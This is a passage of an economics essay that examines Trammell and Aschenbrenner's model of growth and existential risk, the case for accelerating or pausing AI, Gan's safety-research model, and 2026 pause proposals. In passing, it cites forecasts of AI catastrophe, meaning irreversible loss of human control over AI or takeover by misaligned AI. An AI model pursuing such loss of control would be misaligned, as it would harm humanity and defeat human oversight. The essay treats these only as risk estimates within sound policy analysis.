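Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate a lower bound for the safety elasticity, β, from an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2024). Shulman and Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points from 1.85 percent, a relative cut of about 5.4 percent. World consumption over the decade is worth about $626 trillion in today's money, so the programme would cost 0.064 percent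 of it. For spending that small to reduce risk by that much, β must be at least 86.7.

If β stayed that high, the long-run decline in the hazard rate at γ = 1.5 would be almost 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent. But the calculation covers only the first 0.064 percent of consumption that society gives up. In the simulation, people eventually give up more than 99 percent of what they could consume, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the long-run path of risk depends on how well safety measures work at that extreme. Early spending can go to cheap and neglected measures such as disease monitoring, which leaves later spending to deal with the remaining dangers.

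Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the calculation cannot show whether the elasticity is constant. They conclude from it only that safety spending has diminishing returns over at least some range, and say this would hold even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1,000. But the estimated proportional cut in risk is only about 85 times the proportional sacrifice, so the conclusion no longer follows if the benefit is overestimated by more than a factor of about 85.

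A β of 86.7 would also undermine the assumption that societies behave as a planner would. At today's hazard rate and γ = 1.5, the expected loss from consuming one percent more would be over fifteen times the gain, so a planner would already be giving up consumption for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, although they think this greatly understates the total effort. If Shulman and Thornley are right about what safety spending can achieve, actual policy is very far from what the planner would choose, and greater wealth may not bring it closer. If they are wrong, the main numerical evidence for a high β disappears.

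## What the argument implies for speeding up AI

Some readers have taken *Existential Risk and Growth* as a case for building AI faster. In *AI acceleration*, an issue of the newsletter *Faster, please!*, James Pethokoukis compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where going slowly means spending longer on each one. If developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time in danger. He concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM similarly advises business executives to use caution to guide AI's development rather than slow it.

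Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing about strict regulation sooner. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" could be read as saying that society should never give up much consumption for safety, but they say their paper gives no reason to believe this.

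The case for general growth supports faster AI only if governments respond to the danger, most of the danger comes from having AI rather than from developing it, and safety work speeds up along with everything else.

### Rivals in place of a planner

Carl Shulman objected that the first version of the model assumes away "approximately all of the problem" by using a single planner. Another user quoted the objection in a November 2020 comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner's forum post announcing the draft. A planner choosing for all of humanity would build no nuclear weapons, and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. Real governments built the weapons and did not prepare. Even the largest country contains only a small fraction of the people whom safety measures protect, and its politicians care more about their own terms of office. Countries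 also build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered.

Growth may help with the first of these problems. A richer country has more reason to protect its own citizens, even if it ignores everyone else's. But wealth does little to end an arms race, because a rich country can fear defeat as much as a poor one. More concern for the distant future might not help either, since it also raises the value of controlling that future. Competition between AI companies raises similar problems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology.

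Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy may be far from optimal, but reply that it only has to respond eventually. They argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if the policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. In their model of state risk, acceleration does no harm even without any policy, provided that everything affecting the hazard rate speeds up together. So although Shulman's objection removes the main reason to expect that advanced technology will become safe, it doesn't by itself show that acceleration is dangerous.

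Acceleration can do harm when safety fails to keep pace, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show with a counterexample. Suppose that danger grows with the level of technology, while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable that nobody can speed up. The hazard rate is

δ = A × (1 + t)^(−2), with A = (1 + t)^k.

Cumulative risk is then 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1. When k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2, so humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving forever. Raising k to 0.75 doubles cumulative risk to 4 and cuts that chance to 1.8 percent. Raising k to 1 or more makes cumulative risk infinite and catastrophe certain.

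Treaties, inspections and regulators' experience may well improve at a roughly fixed pace, since faster AI research does little to speed up negotiations. How long a policy failure must last to matter also depends on the technology. If the most dangerous stage of AI development takes only a few years, a failure lasting a few years is long enough to matter.

### Danger from developing AI

Nuclear arsenals pose state risk for as long as they exist. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system poses transition risk, because the danger comes from taking the step. To include it, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the speed of technological progress, dA/dt, to their hazard equation:

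δ = k × A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ measures how sharply the hazard rate rises with speed. Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ but halves the time spent at each level of technology. If policy doesn't change, this multiplies the risk of passing through each level by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, and each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens, as in Jones's Russian roulette. Acceleration lowers risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. For AI, ζ might exceed 1 if developers who hurry have less time to learn from one system before they build the next.

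A planner who is already giving up consumption for safety would respond to the extra danger by giving up more. A brief acceleration then raises risk only if ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2, α = −1 and ζ = 2.5, the threshold is 5 when γ is 1.5, so the acceleration lowers risk. When γ is 3, the threshold falls to 2 and the same acceleration raises risk. The table shows the effect of briefly doubling the speed of technological progress.

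| Policy | Consumption | Hazard rate | Risk of passing through each level of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | Unchanged | 5.7 times as high | 2.8 times as high |
| Planner with γ = 1.5 | Falls by 50% | 1.4 times as high | Falls by 29% |
| Planner with γ = 3 | Falls by 35% | 2.4 times as high | Rises by 19% |

Higher curvature weakens the case for speed here, although it strengthens the case when all risk is state risk. When γ is high, the pain of cutting consumption rises quickly with the size of the cut, so the planner cuts less in response to the new danger. At these values of β and ζ, acceleration no longer lowers risk when γ is above about 2.3.

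The favourable result at γ = 1.5 requires society to halve its consumption for as long as the acceleration lasts, which no government is likely to attempt. It also assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once, which is true of monitoring wastewater for new diseases but not of protective equipment, since every laboratory needs its own. The higher threshold applies only once the planner has started paying for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation that is about 25 years away, so the threshold for a modest acceleration today would be 1. They describe this part of their work as far from a thorough study, and the formula covers only brief accelerations.

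The December 2025 version finds that the safest growth rate is above zero, and 2PM takes this as support for speeding up AI. But that rate could still be lower than today's.

The safest speed of progress depends on the mix of state and transition risk. Suppose ζ is 2 and policy stays fixed, so that doubling the speed halves cumulative state risk and doubles cumulative transition risk. If state risk contributes 0.4 and transition risk 0.1 at the present speed, the safest course is to go twice as fast, which reduces the total from 0.5 to 0.4. If the contributions are reversed, the safest course is to go half as fast, which reduces the total by the same amount.

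In a 2020 comment under leopold's post, Trammell guessed that about 80 percent of the current hazard comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. But Trammell distinguished the current hazard from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of roughly 20 percent risk for the whole century, most of which comes from future developments. So even if state risk dominates today, transition risk may dominate when developers build much more powerful AI.

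### Faster AI without faster safety work

The state-risk result holds only for what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "perfectly balanced acceleration". They note that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Making AI more capable without speeding up safety research would also be unbalanced, so the result does not cover it.

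Even general economic growth might upset the balance. A reader commenting on Aschenbrenner's post in 2019 raised two arguments for this, from the AI safety writers Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Dai argues that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and currently receives less effort, so slower growth would leave more time to solve the problem. Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. If so, a richer world with more researchers and chips would speed up the dangerous work most.

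AI might also speed up safety research. Gan models a leading AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capability research, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. Besides state hazard, Gan includes step hazard, which accrues with each gain in capability regardless of speed. This corresponds to ζ = 1. Slowing down therefore leaves total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, unless the extra time goes to productive safety research.

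Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk from AI. Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group judged that going at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, not necessarily extinction. The group also judged that government limits on each company's risk could reduce this chance to about 40 percent. To match the 40 percent figure, Gan assumes that each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

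Gan then considers a company that stops improving its models for a year and puts all its computing power into safety. Afterwards it follows its original development path a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, this takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the company uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

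If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research enough to cause the same one-year delay raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The drop from 75 to 8 percent therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on Gan's assumptions about how safety research works. Other forecasters estimate much lower risks. Gan cites one group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

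### How much danger AI growth is worth

Curvature also determines how much danger people should accept for the wealth AI might bring. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) considers AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Society can switch it off at any time and keep the gains. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10 percent more consumption is worth more than 1 percent of the value of life. Society should therefore switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

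Jones starts from a value of six years' consumption. With log welfare (γ = 1), this value takes 40 years to rise from six to ten. Over that time, consumption grows about 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ at 2, society should stop after about four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent; with γ at 3, after less than two and a half years, at about 2 percent.

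The answer changes if AI also helps people live longer, an exception that Faster, please! also mentions. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do, so even people with a high γ might accept considerable danger to gain them.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner also find that the benefits of AI do not always justify the danger. They calculate that a representative person would devote substantial resources to reducing extinction risk, and in some cases would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI. They conclude that current spending on AI safety is far too low. In the April 2026 revision, they add that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment.

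These results make it hard to argue for faster AI on grounds of both wealth and safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, lasting safety requires γ above 1, but the argument that faster AI would make everyone enormously better off relies on a low γ.

### Centuries of growth and months of AI development

Under leopold's post, the same reader asked why the first model's graphs covered hundreds of years when AI risk discussions usually concerned the next 20 to 100. Another user replied that different parameter values could shorten the timescale to decades, but agreed that if AI arrives first, the long-run benefits of growth may never come. Forecast timelines have since become much shorter. Aschenbrenner's own *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted human-level AI by the late 2020s, and the AI Futures Project's dangerous period lasts only 18 months.

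Growing wealth can lower the hazard rate very little in that time. At 2 percent growth, society becomes about 3 percent richer in 18 months, which lowers the hazard rate by only about 0.6 percent even at the long-run rates in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the reduction would be about 3 percent. Under Gan's assumptions, a single month of safety research lowers the hazard rate by more than that.

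A short pause also adds little risk in their model. Stopping all technological progress for a year at today's assumed hazard rate adds 0.001 to cumulative risk, which lowers the 65 percent chance of long-run survival by less than 0.1 percentage points. A pause would improve humanity's odds if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.1 percentage points. This calculation leaves out danger from AI systems already in use, which could make waiting much more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds at most 0.03 to cumulative hazard while the company waits. A pause near the end of development, when models are far more dangerous, can raise the overall risk.

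Several proposals from 2026 would temporarily slow the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In July, Semafor reported on a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier research together while the industry prepares for safe development. "We're not exactly de-growthers," said Kokotajlo, of the project. In August the group proposed limits for American companies, such as a maximum existential risk of 1 percent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that slower capability gains could give researchers another year or two for safety work and testing. He added that safety researchers can now get much more done than a few years earlier because they have better models to work with.

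None of these proposals would cause the permanent stagnation that Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against. They say that people who care about survival should support safety measures that are well targeted and do little to slow general progress, and a temporary limit on frontier AI could be one. But if AI becomes the main source of progress in other fields, slowing it will hold back general progress more. Competition also limits how long one country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in about a year. A joint pause would avoid that limit, but only if both countries kept to it.
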